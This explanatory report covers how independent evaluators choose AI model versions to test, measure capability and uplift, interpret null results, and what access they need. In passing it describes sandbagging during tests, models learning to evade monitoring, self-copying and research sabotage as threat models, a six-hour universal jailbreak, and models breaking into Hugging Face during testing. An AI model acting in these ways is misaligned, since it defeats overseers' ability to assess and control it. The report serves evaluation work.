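# Which AI models independent evaluators should test, and what access they need

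## What does an outside evaluator do, and what must be settled before testing starts?

An outside evaluator, or third-party evaluator, is an organisation that tests AI models built by another company. That company, the developer, controls who may use the model and on what terms. Most of the models tested are large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, with suitable tools, carry out long tasks unsupervised. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models before release. Outside evaluators check or extend part of that work, mainly where a model might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems, or might act beyond human control.

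The usual argument for outside evaluation is that a developer has a commercial stake in the result, and outsiders may have expertise and methods the developer lacks. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* before taking its current name in February 2025. The paper describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. The institute's staff thought the science was too new for anyone to certify a system as safe.

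Governments run some of the evaluators. Britain set up the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) after the first AI safety summit in 2023, and it tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and the risk of misuse, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Its American counterpart, CAISSI, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its mandate includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the American centre receives $10 million a year,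 about an eighth of the British budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

Other evaluators are private. METR, a nonprofit, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself, measured by how long they take humans. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, has a Virology Capabilities Test. Apollo Research and Irregular are firms. Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model pursues aims it hides from its users, and Irregular specialises in security. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists all four as organisations whose tests or assessments the company has used. Academics do much of the work that involves human participants. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such experiments or were running them. Six worked at universities, seven at independent research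 institutions, one in government and one at an AI company.

### Capability and uplift

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Evaluators need separate tests for what the model tends to do by default and for what its safeguards let through. The cheapest capability evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluators also give models tools and set them multi-step tasks. UK AISI has made extensive use of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand, which covers fewer subjects in more depth.

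A high benchmark score does not show how much a model helps the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of an illness and asked them which conditions might explain it and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each had one language model to consult, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the descriptions directly, but people who consulted the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people who consulted a model. The groups did not differ significantly on what the patient should do.

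The transcripts show where people lost the benefit of the models' ability. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out some of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many people then failed to include it in their final answer. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are no guide to current systems. Conversely, a model that cannot finish a task alone may still get a person past the one step that had stopped them, so people can achieve either more or less with a model than its benchmark score suggests.

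That second quantity is called uplift, the improvement in people's performance on a task when they have the AI, compared with a stated baseline. An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without AI and compares their results. Paskov and colleagues call the word a misnomer because some trials find no improvement. In the medical experiment, the uplift in naming medical conditions was negative.

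Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares four usages. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. UK AISI ties the term to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. Anthropic uses it in a similar way for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but without defining a method. In a 2024 document, OpenAI used it to mean the gain in a model's own performance from one version to the next, rather than a gain in human performance. OpenAI has since moved closer to the others. Its 2025 account of external testing describes how specialists tried out biological scenarios on a model and scored how far it could help a novice. These scores are expert estimates of uplift, since nobody in that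 exercise compared novices who had the model with novices who did not.

The size of any uplift depends on the baseline as much as on the AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with beginners, the comparison group had the internet, but the researchers blocked all known tools based on language models. Keeping AI out of the comparison group is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours. If the comparison group gets AI help in either way, the two groups become more alike and the measured uplift is smaller than the true one.

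### One name, several versions

A single product name can refer to several things. During training, the developer periodically saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. An evaluator who tests before release may receive an early checkpoint that differs from the model the public gets. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Developers sometimes make a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. The deployed product is the model plus whatever the company adds around it, such as tools, usage limits and safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers.

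If an evaluator asks the deployed product for a dangerous procedure and gets nothing useful, the model may be unable to produce it, the model may have refused, or a classifier may have blocked the answer. Only the first explanation concerns capability, and the evaluator may be unable to tell from the outside which one is correct. Testing a helpful-only model with the classifiers switched off largely rules out the other two. For this reason, AI Security Institute staff asked for both the helpful-only version and the version due for release, and for the ability to turn the safeguards on and off. OpenAI likewise reports that organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested its models with and without safety mitigations.

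The deployed product is still the right version to test for what a member of the public could get out of it on release day. But if its safeguards later fail, or someone steals a copy of the model without them, the result from the helpful-only version is the relevant one.

### Why a null result is weaker than a positive one

How well a model performs in a test depends on how hard the evaluator works to draw out its abilities, which is called elicitation. UK AISI's early methods were to reword the prompts, adjust settings such as the randomness of the answers, train the model further on similar tasks (fine-tuning), bypass its safeguards, and build software around it that supplies tools or queries it repeatedly. Its staff wrote that they had a long way to go before they could claim to come near the most a well-motivated actor might achieve.

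Success on a dangerous task is stronger evidence about a model's capability than failure. If a model completes the task once and the evaluator has checked the result, the model can do it under those conditions. If the model fails, the evaluator has learned only that the prompts, tools and number of attempts used did not bring out the capability. To conclude that the model lacks it, the evaluator would have to rule out every other prompt, tool and fine-tuning run that someone else might try.

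*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines the two possible errors in an evaluation. In a false negative, evaluators miss a dangerous capability that the model has, and in a false positive, they overestimate what the model can do.

Chance alone can cause a false negative. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a model succeeds once in fifty attempts on average, an evaluator has an 82% chance of seeing only failures in ten attempts, and a 13% chance in a hundred. Ten failures out of ten are therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 26%. A success rate of one in fifty may be enough for an attacker who can easily check each result, as is often possible with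 computer code.

More attempts do not make up for poor elicitation, because a bad prompt can keep failing. They also do not help if the model is sandbagging, OpenAI's term for intentionally underperforming or hiding abilities when the model detects a test. Some evaluators therefore ask to read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, because it may show signs of deliberate failure.

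Uplift trials can also produce false negatives because people vary, and a small trial cannot separate a real effect from that variation. Kelly and colleagues say that a trial with 30 people in each group has less than a 20% chance of detecting a moderate effect (0.4 standard deviations). The figure depends on the significance threshold, and a standard calculation gives about one in three at the conventional 5% threshold and about one in ten at the 0.5% threshold that they recommend for new claims. At either threshold, such a trial would miss most real effects of that size. Samples in this field are often not much larger. The median was 110 participants among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees. Evaluators who report "no significant uplift" should therefore also report the confidence interval, so that readers can see how large an effect remains possible.

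Positive results need checking too. The test questions may have appeared in the model's training data, an automatic grader may accept a wrong answer, and evaluators who tune prompts on the same tasks they use for scoring will overstate the model's ability. UK AISI guarded against this last error by using separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Evaluators can usually settle such doubts by examining the particular success, but a null result has no comparable event to examine. Its strength as evidence depends on how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to succeed. A failure by a helpful-only model after weeks of work that included fine-tuning is much better evidence of a real limit than a failure by the public product after an afternoon of testing.

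### Which models, and what access

Much of the preparation for a test falls to the evaluator. It has to decide which route to harm to examine, whether the imagined user is a beginner or an expert, what baseline to compare with, and ideally what score would be high enough to cause concern. UK AISI drafted its methods and the outline of its reports before it received a model, so that it could spend its limited time with the model on testing.

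Two decisions usually need the developer's cooperation, and the meaning of every result depends on them. One is which models to test, including which developers' models and which versions. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best available, and it conceded that this could miss others that pose a risk. The choice of models also limits what anyone can conclude from the results. Kelly and colleagues list it as a threat to validity when researchers test one model and draw conclusions about "AI assistance" in general.

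The other decision is what access the evaluator gets, which Charnock and colleagues divide into access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model ranges from sending it questions to inspecting its internal workings and retraining it. Information includes the developer's own test results, the training data and the design of the safeguards. An evaluator who knows the developer's score can notice when their own set-up is falling short, which they might otherwise mistake for a limit of the model.

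Time limits how much evaluators can use the other two. In UK AISI's early scheme, automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Closer manual work took one to two weeks, and full expert red teaming, with an uplift study where warranted, could take several weeks. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. In that time, an evaluator can run the automated tests and start the manual work, but has no time for an uplift study.

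## Which models, and which versions of them, should be tested?

An evaluator with a few days or weeks of access cannot test everything a developer has. The developer may be selling several versions of one model, using a stronger one internally, and training a third. The evaluator would learn something different from testing each of them.

| Version tested | Question the test can answer | What it leaves open |
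|---|---|---|
| Release candidate (the version the developer intends to launch) | Should the launch go ahead, and with what precautions? | What staff or the model did before the test, and what later updates will change |
| Earlier checkpoint | Is a dangerous capability emerging while there is still time to act? | Whether further training has raised or lowered the capability |
| Deployed product | What can a customer get out of it today? | What the model could do if the safeguards failed |
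| Strongest internal model | What could staff, a thief or the model itself do before any release? | What the public will eventually get |
| Minor update | Do the earlier results still hold? | Anything outside the repeated tests |
| Open-weight model | What can anyone do with it after removing its safeguards? | How far better tools or further training will take it |

One model can belong in several rows. For example, a release candidate is often also the developer's strongest internal model, and the developer may be about to publish its weights (its numerical parameters).

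### With and without safeguards

Many evaluators get a version between the helpful-only model, which shows capability, and the deployed product, which shows what a user can obtain. OpenAI describes its products' protections against cyber abuse as layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and a search for abuse after it has happened. An evaluator may have one layer removed and still be restricted by another.

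In April 2026, SecureBio had access for a week to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had switched off the biological content filter, but the trained refusals remained. The newer checkpoint refused none of the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test and scored 52.0%, better than every human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio also set nine tasks in which the model used specialised biological software to design proteins. On most of these, the checkpoint refused so often that the evaluators could conclude little from the remaining answers. Three of SecureBio's biologists then questioned the checkpoints by hand for about 22 hours in total, and refusals again made it hard to find the limits of the models' knowledge.

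The same access was also unsuitable for judging the deployed product. The newer checkpoint refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4, but SecureBio had tested GPT-5.4 with its classifiers on, so it drew no conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave once deployed. Refusal counts can also mislead. In one protein-design task, the checkpoint declined in every run but still earned points because it then described an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria.

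For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. An evaluator with both versions can run the same tasks on each and attribute any difference in results to the safeguards.

Determined users try to get around refusals, so a test of the deployed product must do the same. The Decoder reported that UK AISI staff took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that defeated its public safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The published finding therefore applies to the safeguards as they were before the update.

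One model can also have more than one deployed version. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses less and is open only to vetted security specialists. A test of the ordinary version does not show what those specialists, or someone who stole one of their logins, could get the model to do.

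Whether a risk claim needs both kinds of test depends on how the developer argues for it. Suppose the developer claims that a release will not give attackers substantial help. If the argument is that the model lacks the ability, a thorough test of the helpful-only version is enough. If the argument is that the safeguards will hold, the evaluator has to know how easily they fail and what the model could do without them. A jailbreak that takes six hours to find is a serious problem if the model can take over a company's network, but a minor one if the model can do little to help attackers.

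*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues on similar grounds that companies should report results from before and after they add safeguards. It applies the idea to four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using thresholds it calls arbitrary (60% accuracy and 20% compliance). The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used scores on a set of chemistry questions as a proxy. The case study therefore shows how to combine the two measurements, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous those four models were. It also shows that when companies publish only one of the measurements, outsiders may have to estimate the other.

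### One name, two checkpoints

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported tests of a new Anthropic model. The hardest tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with built-in weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, and it completed 22 steps on average. It could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

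A month later the institute had a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. There are therefore two different sets of results for how well Mythos Preview attacks networks, one for each checkpoint.

Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to establish that the true success rate on The Last Ones doubled. If both checkpoints had the same true rate, the probability of a split at least as uneven as three successes in ten against six in ten would be about 0.37 (Fisher's exact test, two-sided), so chance is a reasonable explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six in ten. An evaluator would need between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance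 of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. A full run with the older Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85 by the institute's later estimate, so fifty runs of one checkpoint at that price would cost $4,250. The price of the runs need not keep samples this small, although limits on time and usage may.

The Cooling Tower results are better evidence of a change. The newer checkpoint's three successes prove that it can finish that range under test conditions, but not that the older one never could. UK AISI concluded that later versions of a model can change the institute's estimates of the frontier, meaning the best that any model can do, without a new product release. The results on both ranges together make that plausible, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

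Published figures can also change in smaller ways. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), the institute first reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs. The institute's May post gave 3 of 10 without explaining the change. Readers can interpret such numbers only if the evaluator states which checkpoint it tested, when it ran the tests, which safeguards were active and what the token limit was.

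Evaluators cannot repeat every test after every update, so they need a rule for when to retest. AI Security Institute staff suggested retesting after a significant change to the system, such as adding a web search tool, greatly increasing how much text the model can take in at once, training it further in a specialized field, or letting customers fine-tune it. They also counted changes outside the company as reasons to retest. If someone publishes better software for running AI agents, or a new way around safeguards, an old result may no longer describe what people can do with the model, even if the model itself has not changed.

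Developers can hand over earlier checkpoints sooner, which gives evaluators more time, but these checkpoints may differ from the released model. The institute considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models, provided they were similar enough to the version due for release, but said that nobody knew how to define "similar enough". In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, OpenAI said that it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of its o3 model. An evaluator with both can do the slow work on the early checkpoint and then repeat some of the tasks on the final one, especially those the early checkpoint nearly solved. If an evaluator tests only the early checkpoint, its failure at a task is weak evidence that the released model would fail too.

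### Models in use before release

Outside tests usually take place shortly before a launch. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues against concentrating them at that point. An AI model can endanger people while it is still inside the company, whereas cars and medical devices are tested before sale because they mainly endanger customers. Thieves may copy the model's weights, employees may misuse it in secret, and the model may pursue aims that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. It could pursue such aims even during training. If staff have already been using the model for months, a test just before launch comes too late to prevent misuse or misbehaviour in that period, and it does little to prevent theft at any time.

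METR added that a company can end misuse by customers by withdrawing the model, and misuse by staff by stopping internal use, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. It therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, secure the weights early, and test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It still called testing before release probably necessary, because it can prevent harms like cybercrime by customers.

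Much of this was conjecture in January 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes the breach and quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, as saying, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." The breach confirms METR's claim that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. It is weaker evidence that testing earlier would prevent such harm, because the breach happened during a test. Earlier tests need secure environments, because otherwise they create the same danger sooner.

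Test results obtained before a model is used internally can affect the developer's decisions about it. In August 2026, OpenAI said after internal evaluations that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on its own scale, in its next major model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By Astra's launch in September, OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model of this class must pass before staff may use it. Because OpenAI ran these tests itself, they give outsiders no independent check on its decisions.

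Still, there are practical reasons to test public products first. Evaluators told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model where they used to get weeks, and that they often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Testing a model that a few thousand employees use leaves less time for one that millions of people can use, including people the company knows nothing about. Evaluators can also buy access to a released product, but they can test an internal model only if the developer agrees.

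The strength of this case depends on the harm. The number of users is a reasonable guide to the risk of misuse by customers, since more users include more people with bad intentions. It is a poor guide to the risk of theft or of a model acting on its own, because one thief or one badly supervised group of AI agents is enough to cause the harm. Testing an internal model can also benefit the public, since many internal models later become products and the tests can serve as a first round. A sensible compromise is to run short automated tests on the strongest internal model before its use spreads through the company. Evaluators would then do the slower manual work on that model if the results are alarming, and on the release candidate if they are not.

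Tests of this kind cannot settle some doubts about internal use. METR, which also received OpenAI's updated answers to the questionnaire for its pilot Frontier Risk Report, warned in its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that future models might seem better behaved only because they had learned to evade the company's monitoring. It said a traditional pre-release test could not settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

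### Open-weight models

Evaluators need nobody's permission to test an open-weight model once its weights are public. They can run as many tests as they can pay for, fine-tune the model, and keep a copy so that others can later repeat the work on the same version.

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run a copy on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor use, run classifiers or ban accounts. The refusals trained into the model remain, but UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that people with the weights can often reverse them easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused one of the institute's cyber tasks, the institute got past the refusal by trying again a few times, without having to reverse the training. There is therefore little difference between what an open-weight model can do and what a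 user can get it to do. Evaluators should test these models after removing the refusals and, where the budget allows, after fine-tuning for the dangerous task.

A developer also cannot take back weights once they are published. If a test finds a serious problem in a closed model a month after launch, the developer can restrict or withdraw the model. If the weights are already public, evaluators can only warn the people who have to defend themselves. A test meant to influence the decision to publish must therefore happen before publication, and there may be very little time for it. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint preliminary assessment on 23 July, but they could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted (CAISI,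 2026).

The urgency of such tests depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026, UK AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It tested two models, each a candidate for the strongest open-weight model at its release, and looked for the closed models they matched. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the Last Ones range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the range, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in cyber capability, so its lag there was more than seven months.

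The institute made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' abilities, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It also said that the estimate can't be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities, such as biology. Other measurements give different lags, even for the same model. The American centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across cybersecurity, software, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

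The British comparison also matched the open-weight models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 sharply advanced the frontier. It is unknown whether open-weight models will stay equally far behind after that jump, and Kimi K3's results are mixed. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs, only about three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. But in a separate test of 41 software vulnerabilities, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of them.

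CAISI and UK AISI tested the American models in that comparison with their safeguards switched off, so the figures compare what the models can do, not how useful each would be to an ordinary attacker. The public versions of the American models have their safeguards switched on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. A weaker model could be more useful to an ordinary attacker if the stronger one refuses to help.

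### When a developer refuses access

In the Future of Life Institute survey, xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, said it intended to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to name them. Outsiders can still learn a lot about such companies once a product is on sale. For example, METR occasionally evaluates released models without the developer's involvement.

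American government staff have learned the most this way about Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. In a 2025 evaluation, NIST found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Evaluators can also use such tests to check a company's claims. According to The Decoder, the American centre found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than DeepSeek's technical report suggested.

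Evaluators can learn less about a closed model. If an evaluator gets it to complete a dangerous task through an ordinary customer account, that shows both that the model can do the task and that its safeguards failed. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the model cannot do the task, because the safeguards stay on and may have blocked it. Customers also get access only after the company has decided to release a model, and they cannot use models the company keeps to itself. If the company refuses to give evaluators more access, more uncertainty remains about its model than about a comparable one that outsiders have tested properly. Evaluators can take that into account when deciding where to spend their time, but the refusal is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

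### Choosing under a fixed budget

An evaluator with a fixed budget can rank models and versions by scoring each from 0 to 3 on four factors. This ranking doesn't account for any legal duty to test at a particular stage.

- **Capability jump:** how much the model adds to what the same people can already use. For an open-weight model the comparison is with other open-weight models, because a stronger closed model with working safeguards is no substitute for an attacker.
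- **Reach:** how many people or systems the model can affect. CAISI has used download counts for this, and found that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% of the downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss a month after release. Downloads say little about the single attacker who needs only one copy.
- **Irreversibility:** how hard it would be to undo the harm or withdraw the model after a bad result.
- **Missing evidence:** how little reliable testing of this version already exists.

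One way to combine the scores is

priority = jump × (reach + irreversibility) × missing evidence.

Reach and irreversibility both increase the damage from a missed danger, so the formula adds them. It multiplies by the other two factors because a test is worth little if the model adds nothing new or if others have already tested it well. The scores are rough judgements and the formula is only an illustration. It is useful because it makes evaluators state their reasons and shows which judgements the ranking depends on.

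Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood are four hypothetical models. Alder is a release candidate, much more capable than its predecessor, that will reach millions of people in three weeks. Its developer has shared its own test results. Birch is an open-weight model with no independent test results, and its weights will be public in ten days. Cedar comes from Alder's developer and is more capable than Alder. Only the developer's staff use it, and it has wide access to the company's systems. Dogwood is a minor update to a popular product, and outside evaluators tested the previous version two months ago.

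| Model | Jump | Reach | Irreversibility | Missing evidence | Priority at the start | Priority after automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 24 | 12 |
| Birch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Cedar | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 27 | 18 |
| Dogwood | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The first three priorities are too close for their order to mean much. If the evaluator simply added the four scores, Birch would still come first (10), Alder and Cedar would tie (9 each), and Dogwood would stay last (6).

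Suppose the evaluator has twelve staff-weeks, and each model takes one for an automated round and three for close manual work. The evaluator can test in tiers, as in UK AISI's early scheme, where surprising or worrying results from quick tests trigger slower ones. It runs the automated round on all four models, starting with Birch because a warning about Birch loses most of its value in ten days. Birch turns out to be only slightly better than the open-weight models already available, so its jump score falls from 2 to 1. The other three perform as expected. The missing-evidence score falls by one point for every model. These changes give the last column of the table.

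The evaluator spends six of the remaining eight staff-weeks on manual work with Cedar and the helpful-only version of Alder. The last two go to testing Alder's launch version with its safeguards on, because Alder is the model millions of people are about to use. If the developer refuses access to Cedar, the four staff-weeks meant for it can go to manual work on Birch and a longer test of Alder's safeguards. The evaluator should then state in its report on Alder that no outsider has tested the stronger model, because readers might otherwise assume that the results cover all of the developer's models.

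## How does the depth of access change what a test can find, and what does it risk?

Evaluators usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software, like that of ordinary customers, send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. What an evaluator can learn depends on what the API returns, what it lets the evaluator change and how many requests it accepts. With black-box access, the evaluator can send requests and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals or the ability to train it further, and white-box access gives full access to the internals.

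### What evaluators can do at each depth

An evaluator without special access can use only the public product, which may not run the model they want to test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), the product reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. An evaluator who ran hacking tasks through a customer account could therefore publish a score for Opus 5.5 that mostly reflected Opus 4.8's performance.

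Charnock and colleagues say that black-box access before release can also include earlier checkpoints, the helpful-only model, the ability to switch off classifiers and the raw chain of thought. Developers often hide or summarise the chain of thought for customers, but the full text can help explain a failure. A model that works through a problem and makes a mistake may well lack the skill, while one that debates whether to answer may be refusing or deliberately underperforming. The chain of thought can leave out things that influenced the answer, though, so an innocent-looking one does not rule out deliberate underperformance.

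Grey-box access can include token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The probability that it answers a question with the tokens t₁, t₂, … tₖ is

P(answer) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of a token given the question and the tokens before it. Suppose a model would choose the right option on a multiple-choice question 2% of the time. An evaluator who can read the probabilities finds this out with one request. An evaluator who can only collect answers has a 36% chance of seeing no right answer in fifty attempts. The method helps less with long tasks, because a model can succeed at them through countless different sequences of actions. It also helps less when the model reasons at length first, since the probability of the answer then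 depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

Charnock and colleagues also class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. The evaluator trains the model on examples of successful work, then tests it on new tasks of the same kind. If a few examples produce a large improvement, the model probably had most of the ability already. If the evaluator needs many examples, the training may have taught the model something new, in which case the result overstates what the original model can do. It would still indicate what someone who stole the model could train it to do.

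White-box access lets an evaluator see the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and the gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. An evaluator can record the average activations for prompts that look like tests and for prompts that look like ordinary use, and call the difference between them *v*. A simple probe then measures how far the activations *h* on a new prompt point in the direction of *v*. The evaluator can also steer the model by replacing *h* with *h* − α*v* while it runs, where α sets the strength of the change, and see whether it behaves differently. Gradients let the evaluator search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, or train the model towards an objective the evaluator chooses.

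### Information and time

For each kind of information a developer can share, Charnock and colleagues describe a minimal, a substantial and a comprehensive disclosure. For training data, the developer might list the dangerous topics it included, state what proportion of the data they make up, or let evaluators search the datasets under controlled conditions. For test results, disclosure ranges from yes-or-no assurances to full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator given such an assurance can be more confident that it has missed nothing obvious, but it cannot check how well the company ran its own tests.

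With enough information, an evaluator can examine a developer's whole argument about risk. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The company gave METR (2026) non-public material for a review, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. That conclusion is a criticism of the argument and does not mean that the risk is high.

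The time evaluators get varies without an obvious trend. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published dates. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, in one week. It received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before the model's release in August 2025, and it had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

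Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run only existing tests, with no time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Longer periods can delay a release and take up more of the developer's staff time.

An evaluator's information, time and access to the model each affect how useful the others are. An evaluator with one week cannot make much use of hundreds of pages of internal reports. Token probabilities can save some time because they give a precise estimate from fewer requests. But if the evaluator is looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, a full description of the training data is a poor substitute for access to the model's internals.

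### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels (AL). Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Outline of the training data, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), available tools, assurances about internal tests, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
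| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, classifier responses | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with any objective, full access to classifiers | Contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, thresholds of safety filters | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or launch decisions that depend on the result |

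Charnock and colleagues proposed these levels in January 2026, based on research, published accounts of access, and their own reading of the European Union's code of practice, which is the source of the 20 days. They acknowledge that developers may give evaluators more access than is publicly reported, and that others may read the code differently. They believe developers could offer AL2 today.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence institute RUSI, adopts the three levels but moves the raw chain of thought and the system prompt from AL1 to AL2. Readers told only that an evaluator "had AL1 access" therefore can't tell whether it read the model's reasoning. Evaluators should list what they received and use the level only as a summary.

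Even AL1 requires more access than developers usually give. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days of access, and many evaluators had received far less.

### Does deeper access change the findings?

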